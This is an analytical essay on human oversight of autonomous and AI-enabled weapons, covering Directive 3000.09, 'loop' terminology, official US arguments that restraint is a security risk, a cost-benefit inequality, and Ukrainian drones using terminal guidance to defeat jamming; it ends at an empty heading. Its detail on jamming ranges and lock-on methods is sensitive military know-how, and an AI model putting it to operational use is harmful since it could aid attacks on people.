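# Human oversight of AI weapons and the claim that not adopting them is a security risk

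## What AI weapons and human oversight are

Armed forces use software at almost every stage of an attack, from spotting a vehicle in drone footage to steering a missile over its last few hundred metres. Most of this software advises people or carries out a choice a person has already made. Some weapons also select their own targets. Human oversight means any arrangement by which people direct, approve, supervise or stop such weapons. Governments have debated for well over a decade how much of it a weapon needs. Some officials, officers and companies argue that a state that refuses AI weapons, or insists that a person approve every attack, endangers itself because a rival without such limits will beat it. Others, many of them soldiers and military lawyers, argue that oversight makes a force more effective as well as more lawful. People on both sides use the same words for different things,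 and the differences are easiest to see in a single attack.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose an army brigade wants to destroy a howitzer that has been shelling it. The staff first have to find the gun, so a drone films several kilometres of tree line and image-recognition software marks every gun-shaped object in the footage. They then have to identify each object, which could be the howitzer, a tractor, a decoy or one of their own guns. Software can compare its outline with stored examples and assign a probability to each possibility. Guns move after they fire, so the staff must also track the howitzer. Software does this by following it from frame to frame and passing its position between sensors.

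Someone then has to decide whether to strike. They consider whether the gun is a lawful target, who lives in the farmhouse beside it, which weapon is available, and whether the gun is worth using it on. Software can rank the gun against other targets and propose a weapon. During the strike, more software steers the munition. Afterwards, staff assess the damage, perhaps with a program that compares images from before and after.

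Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. Software can do some of the work at every step. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, cites the war in Iran, where AI has already automated or advised on parts of the chain before and after a weapon is fired. But the usual definitions depend mostly on one step, the decision. An officer might accept a target that a program recommended, might pick the howitzer on a screen and fire a missile that homes in on it, or might send a weapon to the tree line, set to hit any howitzer it finds there. These attacks could look identical to the gun crew, but the field has a different name for the machine in each.

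### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and advisory systems

Most definitions in use resemble those in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without ...". One example is the Phalanx, a large Gatling gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that a sailor normally controls the gun directly. When more missiles come in than a person can follow, the operator switches on an automatic mode, and the gun picks its own targets and fires faster than a human could.

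A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With the AIM-120 air-to-air missile, for example, a pilot chooses an enemy aircraft and fires, and the missile's own radar guides it over the last part of its flight. The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may detect, track and identify possible targets, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and steer the weapon to its target, as long as the operator chooses what to attack.

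That choice can cover a group of targets. The directive calls this a "specific target group" and gives as examples a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A type of target, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. Some fairly old weapons count as semi-autonomous under this definition. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes two-stage munitions in which a guided carrier releases smaller munitions over a cluster of targets, and each smaller munition then selects a target with no human involved. The weapon still counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the cluster.

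Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets but do not attack them. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for American forces, brings satellite, drone and other data onto one screen, marks possible targets and helps staff match weapons to them. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, so it does not cover such software, however much it influences the decision to fire.

The definition of an autonomous weapon is broader than the phrase "killer robot" suggests. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross and critics of these weapons use similar wording in their definitions, and that this wording covers ships' close-in guns, missiles that home on radar signals, certain anti-armour weapons and many loitering munitions (small armed aircraft that circle until they find a target to dive on). According to an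 interview in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

Many of those weapons contain nothing that a computer scientist would now call AI. They follow fixed rules, such as firing at any object that approaches at a given speed on a given course. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) distinguishes AI, which is a technology, from autonomy, which is a capability that the technology can supply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, there is no public sign that the Pentagon runs any frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems, such as Claude) inside an autonomous weapon. Newer AI mainly adds the ability to recognise targets that neither emit a radar beam nor move at a missile's speed, such as a truck under a tree.

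### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role in an attack. A weapon with a human in the loop needs a person's approval for each attack. A weapon with a human on the loop picks targets and attacks them while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the weapon's attacks once it is active.

The directive calls a weapon with a human on the loop an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, and requires its design to let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". People who promise that a human will stay "on the loop" are therefore describing a kind of autonomous weapon, even if they don't mean to.

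Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive under the Biden administration, would like to drop the word "loop" altogether. In Horowitz's view, it implies that somebody supervises a weapon continuously, which is untrue even of ordinary munitions. Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile with AI targeting, fired where jamming has cut communications. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then switches on its seeker, looks for a target and destroys it. Nobody can overrule the missile after launch. Horowitz sees human judgment in both the authorisation and the launch, and considers the missile little different from an AIM-120 with a smarter seeker. The word "loop" can also obscure which decisions a human approves. A general who approves a mission can honestly claim to be in a loop of a kind, even though no one approves the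 individual shots.

The complaint about levels is a good one, but the "loop" terms indicate whether anyone can still stop the weapon at a given moment, which "human judgment" does not. That may be what matters most to a civilian near the target.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Writing in *Noteworthy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, describes the January 2023 revision as the first major update. The revision changed the definitions only slightly. It replaced "human operator", which the Federation of American Scientists quoted from the 2012 text at the time, with "operator". This seems to make little difference, because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

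The central rule is that an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be designed to leave the people who command and operate it "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when and how it uses force. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch its functions on and off. Lawyers must review the weapon. The rules do not cover cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

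The text also requires developers to minimise unintended attacks, and it defines "minimise" as reducing them to acceptable levels while the weapon still does its job. It expressly rejects the lowest possible risk as the goal, since a weapon could achieve that by never firing.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from the department's top officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Before development, the officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the weapon has a test plan and a preliminary legal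 review. Before fielding, they require demonstrations rather than plans, a completed legal review, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not work as intended. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithm, target set or operating environment changes substantially.

Four groups of weapons skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
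- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attack, and that fire only at materiel, meaning equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as jamming.

No autonomous weapon meant to attack people appears on that list, so the senior officials must review every such weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

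The directive does not require a human in the loop, ban any type of autonomous weapon, or restrict research, experiments and prototypes. Horowitz says the drafters left out the phrase "human in the loop" on purpose, and complains that senior officials keep citing a rule that does not exist. He has an obvious stake in how people read the directive, but the word "loop" does not appear in it. Nuclear weapons are an exception under a separate document, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear use.

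How the review works in practice is mostly hidden. Nine months after the revision, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it or would. According to Tan, the natural reading of the directive is that the United States does not currently authorise the deployment of offensive, fully autonomous weapons. Tan adds that no report contradicts this, but that the department has not directly denied deploying such weapons, and that projects such as Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce them. Horowitz reads the directive as permitting these weapons once they are approved. The text supports Horowitz that approval is possible, but the public record does not show whether officials have ever approved one.

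The directive is also due to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. An opinion article published the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, still treated the update as forthcoming, and it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has since issued one. The requirements above are from the January 2023 version.

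The memorandum's definition of controllability could matter a good deal for the new text. It requires that military AI be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". Horowitz's missile, which cannot be recalled, would fail this requirement if the Pentagon applied it to each weapon in flight, but very little would change if the Pentagon applied it to a whole fleet between missions.

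### Appropriate judgment and meaningful control

Many governments and campaigners outside the United States prefer another standard, meaningful human control. In the version that most treaty supporters want, a person must have enough information, time and power to decide on the use of force. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, 42 states backed the phrase in a joint statement at the Geneva talks on these weapons in September 2025. Australia was not among them. NATO's principles use the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is close to the American wording. British documents use both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control", the latter to be achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". A state's choice of phrase is therefore at best a rough guide to what it would permit.

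The standards still differ in what they require at the moment of attack. Meaningful human control requires someone to know enough about the specific target and its surroundings, and to have enough time and authority, to make the decision themselves. A weapon that denies them any of these fails the standard, however well it performed in testing. The American standard sets no such minimum. It allows someone higher up the chain of command to exercise judgment before launch, without seeing the specific target or being able to recall the weapon.

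The American policy mostly adds technical and procedural requirements: testing against an adaptive enemy, protection from tampering, trained crews, and approval by senior officials. A crew that approved every shot from a badly tested weapon might meet a minimal definition of human control but would still breach the directive. Fuller definitions also require the weapon to be predictable and reliable, so they are closer to the American policy.

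The US government has consistently opposed the rival phrase "meaningful human control" because, according to Horowitz, it implies a level of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones. This objection is decisive against a version that demands supervision up to the moment of impact, since no artillery shell could meet that standard. It is much weaker against a version that requires an informed choice of target. A gunner cannot recall a shell but has chosen where it will land, whereas a weapon that searches for targets can hit something its operator did not choose.

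Both phrases are vague, and Tan considers them equally so. The American vagueness is deliberate. Tan cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of judgment depends on the setting in which a weapon operates. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, also notes that the standard has lacked a clear definition, a gap that a bill now before Congress would partly fill. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, judged the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons. Flexibility has a sound military reason, because a gun defending a ship in open sea and a drone over a town need different rules, but it also means that an outsider can hardly ever show that a given weapon falls short of the standard.

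### Three hard cases

The Phalanx, in automatic mode against incoming missiles, meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, but it fits the directive's exemption almost exactly because it is a supervised gun defending a crewed ship. Horowitz finds human judgment both in the commander who authorises the gun's use and in the sailor who turns the switch. Meaningful human control is harder to assess. The sailor has perhaps seconds, too few to consider each missile, but knows what turning the switch will do because the gun covers only the space around the ship, runs for a short time and shoots at things that are plainly attacking. The standard would allow weapons to act alone within tight limits if that knowledge counts as control, but would otherwise rule out a defence that navies have relied on for decades, most recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

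A loitering munition that searches an area is harder to classify. The Israeli Harpy flies to a zone, searches for radar signals and dives on a radar that matches its library. It is autonomous because nobody has selected that particular radar, and "enemy radars" is a class of target. A similar munition with a camera, sent after a column of tanks that a scout has just reported, is semi-autonomous because the column is a specific target group. It is therefore exempt from the senior review, although the aircraft and its software could be the same in both attacks. For munitions that lock on to a target after launch, the directive explicitly makes the classification depend on the crew's tactics, which must "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

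Tan gives an example where it is unclear who selected the targets. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander chose that formation, but to hunt the tanks one by one, the drones would have to judge which tanks in the area had belonged to it. The directive does not settle whether that is still the commander's selection or a new one by the machines. If the swarm then attacks something unlawfully, Tan adds, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original targets is responsible. The directive gives no limit in minutes or square kilometres beyond which a group stops being specific. Such a limit would be crude, but commanders would at least know when to ask again.

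The last case is a small attack drone whose operator marks a vehicle on screen, then loses the radio link to jamming a few seconds before impact. Onboard software tracks the vehicle and finishes the attack. The directive explicitly lists terminal guidance toward a selected target as semi-autonomous, but the human is out of the loop for those seconds and could not abort if a school bus pulled alongside. A pilot who has launched an AIM-120 missile is in much the same position, and most people find that tolerable because the pilot recently chose a specific target.

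Small changes to the example would change the answer. If smoke hides the vehicle and the software picks up a similar one on the far side, the software has selected a target, however the weapon is labelled. If the link fails before the operator has marked anything and the drone looks for a target on its own, that is an autonomous attack, and the weapon needs the senior review if its makers intended such a mode. Under the directive, a drone that can no longer keep to its operator's intentions must either break off the attack or get more input. Jamming rules out getting more input, so a compliant drone would have to break off, but armies buy these drones largely because they can continue an attack when jammed.

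### When the weapon is only part of the system

In all of these cases the autonomy is in a weapon, but Tan doubts that this will last. The company Scale AI promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out multi-step actions and offer commanders courses of action. Tan cannot place such agents in the Pentagon's categories. Individual weapons may become parts of a larger network of machines, in which each drone attacks only the targets that software elsewhere assigns to it. It is unclear whether an operator who selects targets in that network would be exercising judgment or only passing on the software's list.

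*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system and rewriting the definition to match. Tan's more modest proposal would keep the existing categories, specify how narrowly a target group must be defined, and state where AI agents and current systems belong. The broader definition would cover the case both warn about, in which every weapon is semi-autonomous but the combination is autonomous. It would also cover mapping tools, databases and intelligence software that thousands of staff officers use every day, and senior officials could not review every update to them. Tan's version would be easier to administer, but it would leave recommendation software largely outside the weapons rules unless the Pentagon decides otherwise.

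## The argument that not adopting AI weapons is a security risk

Supporters can make a strong case that not adopting AI weapons is a security risk. Machines can detect, decide and shoot faster than people, and in a growing number of fights the faster side wins. If a person must approve each attack, the weapon can act only at human speed, and it can't attack at all once the enemy jams its radio link. Rivals will build weapons that don't need approval, whatever anyone else does. On this view, holding back is the greater risk, because an army that requires approval may lose a war, and losing would do far more harm than the accidents a faster weapon would cause.

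People who argue this way often treat three claims as one: that a military must adopt AI, that it must adopt AI weapons, and that it must drop human approval of each attack. A headquarters that uses software to sort drone footage has adopted AI but no AI weapon. A drone with terminal guidance is an AI weapon, but its operator still chooses the target. Only an autonomous weapon removes human approval of each attack. A government can accept the case for the footage software and reject the case for autonomous weapons. Most of the official documents since 2021 argue for AI in general, and they contain much less argument against human approval than the best-known quotations suggest.

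### From the 2021 commission to a new military command

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an official panel, submitted its *Final Report* to President Biden and Congress in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, led the panel. The report warned that American forces could lose their technical edge within a decade unless they adopted AI faster. It called defending without AI against an enemy who attacks at machine speed "an invitation to disaster". The commissioners expected human operators to fail against cyberattacks, disinformation, drone swarms and missiles without AI's assistance. These examples all concern defense, and the commissioners claimed only that operators would need AI to assist them.

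NSCAI's chapter *AI and Warfare* refers to "the risk of not pivoting fast enough", a phrase similar to language the Pentagon later used in 2026. The commissioners also expected many military uses of AI to "complement, rather than supplant" people, and wanted a human-centred way of fighting to remain the standard for the foreseeable future.

NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* backs AI weapons and judges that forces can use them lawfully if engineers design and test them properly and a human commander or operator authorises their use. It endorses the Pentagon's policy that human judgment must be part of any decision to take life. But it calls a rule requiring a person to authorise every step of an attack "neither realistic nor desirable", because commanders might respond by using cruder, unguided weapons that kill more bystanders.

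That sentence is narrower than a rejection of human approval. The commissioners thought a machine could complete the later steps once a person had authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, as a semi-autonomous weapon does. They also wrote that a weapon left for a long time in a city might need a person's authorisation more often than one operating underwater or in space. So they would have let some weapons run unattended for long periods where few civilians could be hurt. They did not argue that a military that keeps human approval will lose.

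The commissioners also opposed a treaty ban, partly because they expected that Russia and China would not keep any promise they made. The Next Web (2021) reported that critics quickly disputed the commissioners' claim that the United States could use these weapons safely and lawfully. It also noted that Work had earlier spoken of a "moral imperative" to explore AI weapons.

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, promised "attritable, autonomous systems in all domains", meaning machines cheap enough to lose. She said they would cost less, put fewer people in the line of fire and be faster to upgrade. *Autonomous Weapons Are the Moral Choice*, from INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University, presents the speech as an argument that the United States "must field autonomous weapons" to succeed in battle. But an autonomous system can be a supply boat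 or a surveillance drone, so this summary turns a case for autonomous systems into a case for autonomous weapons.

That December, Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, made the plainest official statement against human approval. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he told a defence conference, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. Kendall would let people supervise the AI, the arrangement described earlier as a human on the loop, but he said that anyone who tried to intervene would lose. Such supervision is of limited use if stopping the AI means defeat. He also insisted that the law must hold people responsible for what the AI does. He argued that AI acts much faster than a person, but the published remarks include no trial or combat record to show how often that difference decides a fight.

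Pete Hegseth, the current defense secretary, made speed a rule for the whole Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert to contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes three memos of 9 January 2026 and a speech Hegseth gave three days later. In the AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and writes that staff must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". Among AI researchers, alignment means that a system pursues the goals its makers or users intend. Hegseth does not define the term, and in a passage about cycle times and adoption rates it could conceivably mean agreement between Pentagon offices. In a memo on AI, the more natural reading is that the department should tolerate systems that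 sometimes do the wrong thing.

In the memo, Hegseth says he wants companies' newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" will meet monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where staff must eliminate "blockers", and wants AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". The memo also names seven lead projects. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain. A third project builds agents for office work.

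In the memo, Hegseth neither tells commanders to stop approving attacks nor mentions Directive 3000.09. But the directive is department policy rather than a statute, so the board's power to waive rules, as written, could apply to parts of it.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, came closer to an argument against human approval in March 2026, during the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* recounts two of his examples. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator may not be able to make out by eye what to shoot at. In the other, a laser automatically shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are sleeping. These are good reasons for automatic defence, which the Navy accepted decades ago with the Phalanx, but poor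 ones for a drone that hunts for trucks or people in a town, where the attacker usually has more time and the targets are harder to tell apart.

President Trump's June 2026 order on military AI, NSPM-11, reflects the same fear of falling behind. In the order, the White House complains that earlier administrations slowed adoption with bureaucracy while competitors used AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". It directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay". But the order also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A robust system keeps performing in conditions its designers did not intend. Steerability is "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" toward given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. The order gives officials 120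 days to submit standard testing methods and asks for plans for an AI test range. These requirements include some of the assurance that Hegseth had told staff in January not to wait for.

Commentators disagree on how much the order changes. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that it decisively shifts priority from cautious governance to speed. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" from the Biden memorandum that the order replaced. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, reads speed and safeguards in the same piece as joint requirements rather than a trade-off. The order's text supports Nguyen's reading. It remains uncertain whether officials would hold back a weapon that failed its tests, and Horowitz questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a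 policy of responsible AI.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the lesson he drew from Ukraine was that no single type of drone wins wars and that forces need a system built to adapt. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November which states that the command's mission has official approval and sets 1 October 2027 as the date for its initial capability. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The mission includes "winning the cost exchange", or destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons spent on them. Adaptability and low cost are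 reasons to buy many drones and change them often, but they have no bearing on whether a person approves what the drones attack.

### Why evidence for AI is not evidence against approval

Suppose a brigade needs 40 minutes from first sighting an enemy howitzer to firing at it. Locating the gun, identifying it and choosing a weapon take 39 minutes, and an officer takes one minute to approve the strike. If the brigade buys software that cuts the 39 minutes to nine, it can strike in 10 minutes with the officer still approving the strike.

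A trial that compared the brigade before and after it adopted AI would show a fourfold gain in speed. That would be excellent evidence that the brigade should adopt AI, but not evidence about dropping the officer's approval, because the officer approved the strike both times. Testing the effect of approval would require running the same software with and without the officer, and counting wrong targets as well as minutes. The brigade also would not need an AI weapon to gain this speed, since it could still fire an ordinary shell.

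As AI speeds up the rest of the work, a commander gains proportionally more by removing the officer's approval, which is a difficulty for people who want to keep it. The officer's minute was 2.5% of the old total and is 10% of the new one. If better software cut everything else to one minute, it would be half. Whether the minute matters still depends on the target. If the howitzer drives off after five minutes, the brigade misses it with or without the approval step, but if it drives off after nine and a half, the brigade misses it only because approval took a minute.

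Evidence from AI weapons can mislead in the same way. When an operator marks a vehicle and a drone with terminal guidance gets through jamming and hits it, the result supports both AI weapons and letting a person choose the target.

### The premises

To get from "AI is useful" to "a military must drop human approval of each attack", a supporter needs four premises:

1. AI control wins fights that matter.
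2. Human approval forfeits the gain.
3. Rivals will not hold back.
4. Losing costs more than malfunction.

The premise about winning fights must be about weapons that AI controls, since AI that only helps people decide is compatible with human approval. The fights must also affect the outcome of the war. A weapon that wins every duel by half a second may change little if the side with more shells wins the war anyway.

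For the argument to hold, requiring human approval must also forfeit the gain from AI weapons in those same fights. Approval can do this by causing delay or by depending on a radio link that breaks, and the broken link is the stronger case. Even *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), in which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks Congress for a legal minimum of human involvement, concedes that under jamming, autonomy determines whether a machine continues its mission or goes inert. However, an operator can still choose the target before the link fails. Jamming rules out only approval at the last moment and approval of targets that nobody had found before launch. How much either is worth in combat is an empirical question.

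Kendall has since made the case about rivals at length in a book excerpt. *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* (Kendall, 2026) argues that nobody can stop lethal autonomy or even slow it much. The human "trigger" in a modern weapon is a switch, usually a digital one, and a state could secretly give the software a way to close it. Inspectors could catch this only with detailed design information that no state would hand over. Kendall adds that representatives of several liberal democracies have publicly said they will pursue the technology because they fear less principled nations will. If that is typical, the premise that rivals will adopt these weapons is partly self-fulfilling, because each government's expectation gives the others a reason to share it.

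Being unable to verify that rivals are showing restraint does not prove that they have abandoned it, so that claim needs separate evidence. The 2021 commissioners found "little evidence" that American competitors had equally rigorous procedures, and noted that in Russia and China such procedures are secret if they exist at all. Rivals' recklessness is also a threat only if their weapons work. If weapons without human approval often hit the wrong things, a rival that rushes them into service harms itself first. The premise about rivals therefore does not strengthen the argument in a fight where AI control brings no advantage or where requiring human approval brings no disadvantage.

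The last premise, that losing a major war is worse than suffering a malfunction, sounds the most obvious. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, writes in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that losing to a peer competitor "could pose existential problems" for the United States and its allies. But Pentagon officials choose between policies that make defeat and malfunction somewhat more or less likely, not between a certain defeat and a certain malfunction.

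### The last premise as an inequality

The usual way to compare such risks is to multiply each chance by the loss it would bring. A military should then skip a safeguard, such as a period of testing, only if

**added chance of defeat × cost of defeat > chance of failure avoided × cost of failure**

The left side is the security lost by adopting the safeguard, and the right side is the harm the safeguard prevents. Each chance is the amount by which the safeguard changes the probability of losing a war or having an accident, not the total probability.

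Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a military can field a new autonomous weapon now or test it for six more months. The delay adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a defeat that would do 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm from waiting is 0.001 × 1,000, or 1 unit. The testing cuts the chance of a serious failure from 5% to 2%, which reduces expected harm by 0.03 times the harm of the failure. Testing is therefore worthwhile only if the failure would do more than about 33 units of harm.

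If the likely failure is the loss of a few drones, a harm of perhaps 5 units, the military should field the weapon now. If it is an attack on an ally's warship, a harm of perhaps 100 units, the military should test first. In the second case, the premise that defeat is worse than malfunction is true, since defeat is ten times as bad as the attack, but testing is still the better choice.

The answer also depends heavily on the probabilities. If the delay added one percentage point to the chance of defeat, the harm from the failure would have to exceed about 333 units for testing to be worthwhile. If it added a hundredth of a point, the harm would have to exceed only about 3 units. An official who says that one risk outweighs the other is relying on numbers like these, even without writing them down.

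Neither the January memo nor the June order gives a figure for either risk. The 2021 report warned that the American edge could disappear within a decade, but its executive summary gives no probability. The memo has a classified annex and the order called for one, so officials may have made a calculation in secret. As published, Hegseth's statement that one risk outweighs the other is a judgment that outsiders cannot check.

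Hegseth's comparison applies to both office agents and drone swarms, but one calculation could not cover everything in the memo. An office agent that misfiles a form does little harm, and its users can correct the error the same day, so the comparison favours speed. A swarm that attacks the wrong column of vehicles does serious harm that cannot be undone. Human approval would need a separate calculation, because it delays each attack by seconds or minutes, rather than delaying the first one by months, and prevents only the errors that the person approving would notice.

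Weighing a weapon's failure against the risk of defeat also raises a moral problem, because civilians near the target suffer much of the harm from a failure, while the state that fields the weapon suffers the harm from its own defeat. A planner who counts only national losses will find it easier to justify speed.

### Haste as a security risk

The critics' best reply is that the failure on one side of the inequality can contribute to the defeat on the other, so the two are connected events. A weapon that fires on its own side, or that an enemy has learned to fool, can help lose the war.

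If the invented chances stay the same and the failure does harm only when it leads to defeat, testing is worthwhile when more than about one failure in 30 would lead to defeat. This is because 0.03 divided by 30 is 0.001, the same chance of defeat that the delay adds. The threshold stays at one in 30 whether defeat means a loss of 1,000 units or a billion. So calling defeat existential does not settle the matter in favour of speed, since it raises the stakes of delay and of failure equally.

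*Hands on the Trigger* explains why such failures might be likely. Engineers can trace an error in an older, rule-based weapon, but newer systems learn from examples and can fail without warning when conditions differ from the training data. A model trained on overhead images of Houston, for instance, would do badly on images of Russia or Germany. Enemies can also cause such failures by corrupting the training data or feeding the sensors misleading inputs. ARI's central point is that autonomy is most useful when events move fast and communications fail, which is also when nobody can catch the machine's mistakes.

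An enemy who finds a flaw like this can wait for the right moment and use it against every copy of the weapon at once. A 2% chance of failure is tolerable if it means that one drone in 50 crashes at random, but far worse if it means a 2% chance that the whole fleet stops working on the first day of a war.

The commissioners of 2021 worried that competition would press states to field "new and untested systems" and to favour designs that react so quickly that people have little time to oversee them. They also pointed out that if AI systems routinely fail, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them. Rushing out unreliable systems would then slow adoption. Adopting AI also carries risks for a military that buys no AI weapons. In the ChinaTalk interview, the host sums up by saying that the real danger is less killer drones than generals who trust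 their dashboards too much.

Supporters of speed reasonably reply that no test range reproduces a war and that some faults show up only in use. Hegseth's memo describes a cycle in which operators try a system, report back within days and get an improved version, so that "failure accelerates learning". This works well when failures are visible and do little harm, but badly when they are rare and disastrous, such as an attack on an airliner, because a military cannot let many of them happen in order to learn.

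ARI also argues that early choices are hard to undo. Once a weapon is in service, contractors and units come to depend on it, and Congress finds it harder to add requirements. This favours testing first, though a government also cannot undo losing a war while it tests. The paper proposes requiring companies to show that their systems meet standards for robustness, oversight and explainability before they win a contract. It also proposes a law guaranteeing a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exclusions for time-critical defences and a waiver for commanders.

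The exclusions address both of Michael's examples. A laser defending a base would not have to wait. A five-second delay would make very little difference against a howitzer that stays put for several minutes. An operator whose link is down could not be given those five seconds, so under heavy jamming the outcome would depend on how freely commanders used the waiver. Five seconds is also very little time to check a target, and the delay protects people only if someone uses it to check.

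Even Kendall suggests that a designated official should verify that each autonomous weapon complies with the law of war before it is fielded, much as regulators certify that an aircraft is fit to fly. He also asks whether machines should have to meet a higher standard than soldiers do now. Certification takes time, and Kendall does not say how much delay a country in an arms race can accept.

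## Where AI control helps in combat and what a human decision costs

The war in Ukraine has produced more evidence than any test range on whether AI control wins fights and whether requiring human approval cancels that advantage. Most of this evidence concerns first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small and cheap and carry a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot steers by the drone's video feed, so if the radio link breaks, the pilot can neither see nor steer.

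### How jamming stops an attack and software completes it

Kateryna Bondar interviewed Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). She explains that a jammer broadcasts powerful noise on the frequencies that the drone and its pilot use. Russian units have large jammers that cover wide areas and portable ones that protect a zone of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or gun. Ukrainian jammers also bring down Ukrainian drones. Even without jamming, a hill or building can block the signal, and a delay of two or three seconds in the link makes a moving truck very hard to hit.

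Terminal guidance gets around most of this. Manufacturers told Bondar that the VGI-9 is one of the most widely used systems. The pilot flies to the area by video and watches a readout of signal quality. If interference starts, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has left the jammed zone. The pilot then finds a target, confirms it by eye and locks on, and the onboard software flies the rest of the attack. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the aim toward thinner armour. A similar module from another company, The Fourth Law, costs $50 to $100.

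This works because the software can lock on from outside the jammed area. According to Bondar, it recognises targets in combat from about 1 km away on average, up from 300 metres in earlier versions. Jamming began at roughly 300 metres, so the pilot can now choose the target while the picture is still good. At 100 km/h, a drone takes about 11 seconds to cross the last 300 metres, during which nobody can call it off.

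In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described such an attack on a target 20 km away, apparently a Russian tank. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said.

### How large the gain is

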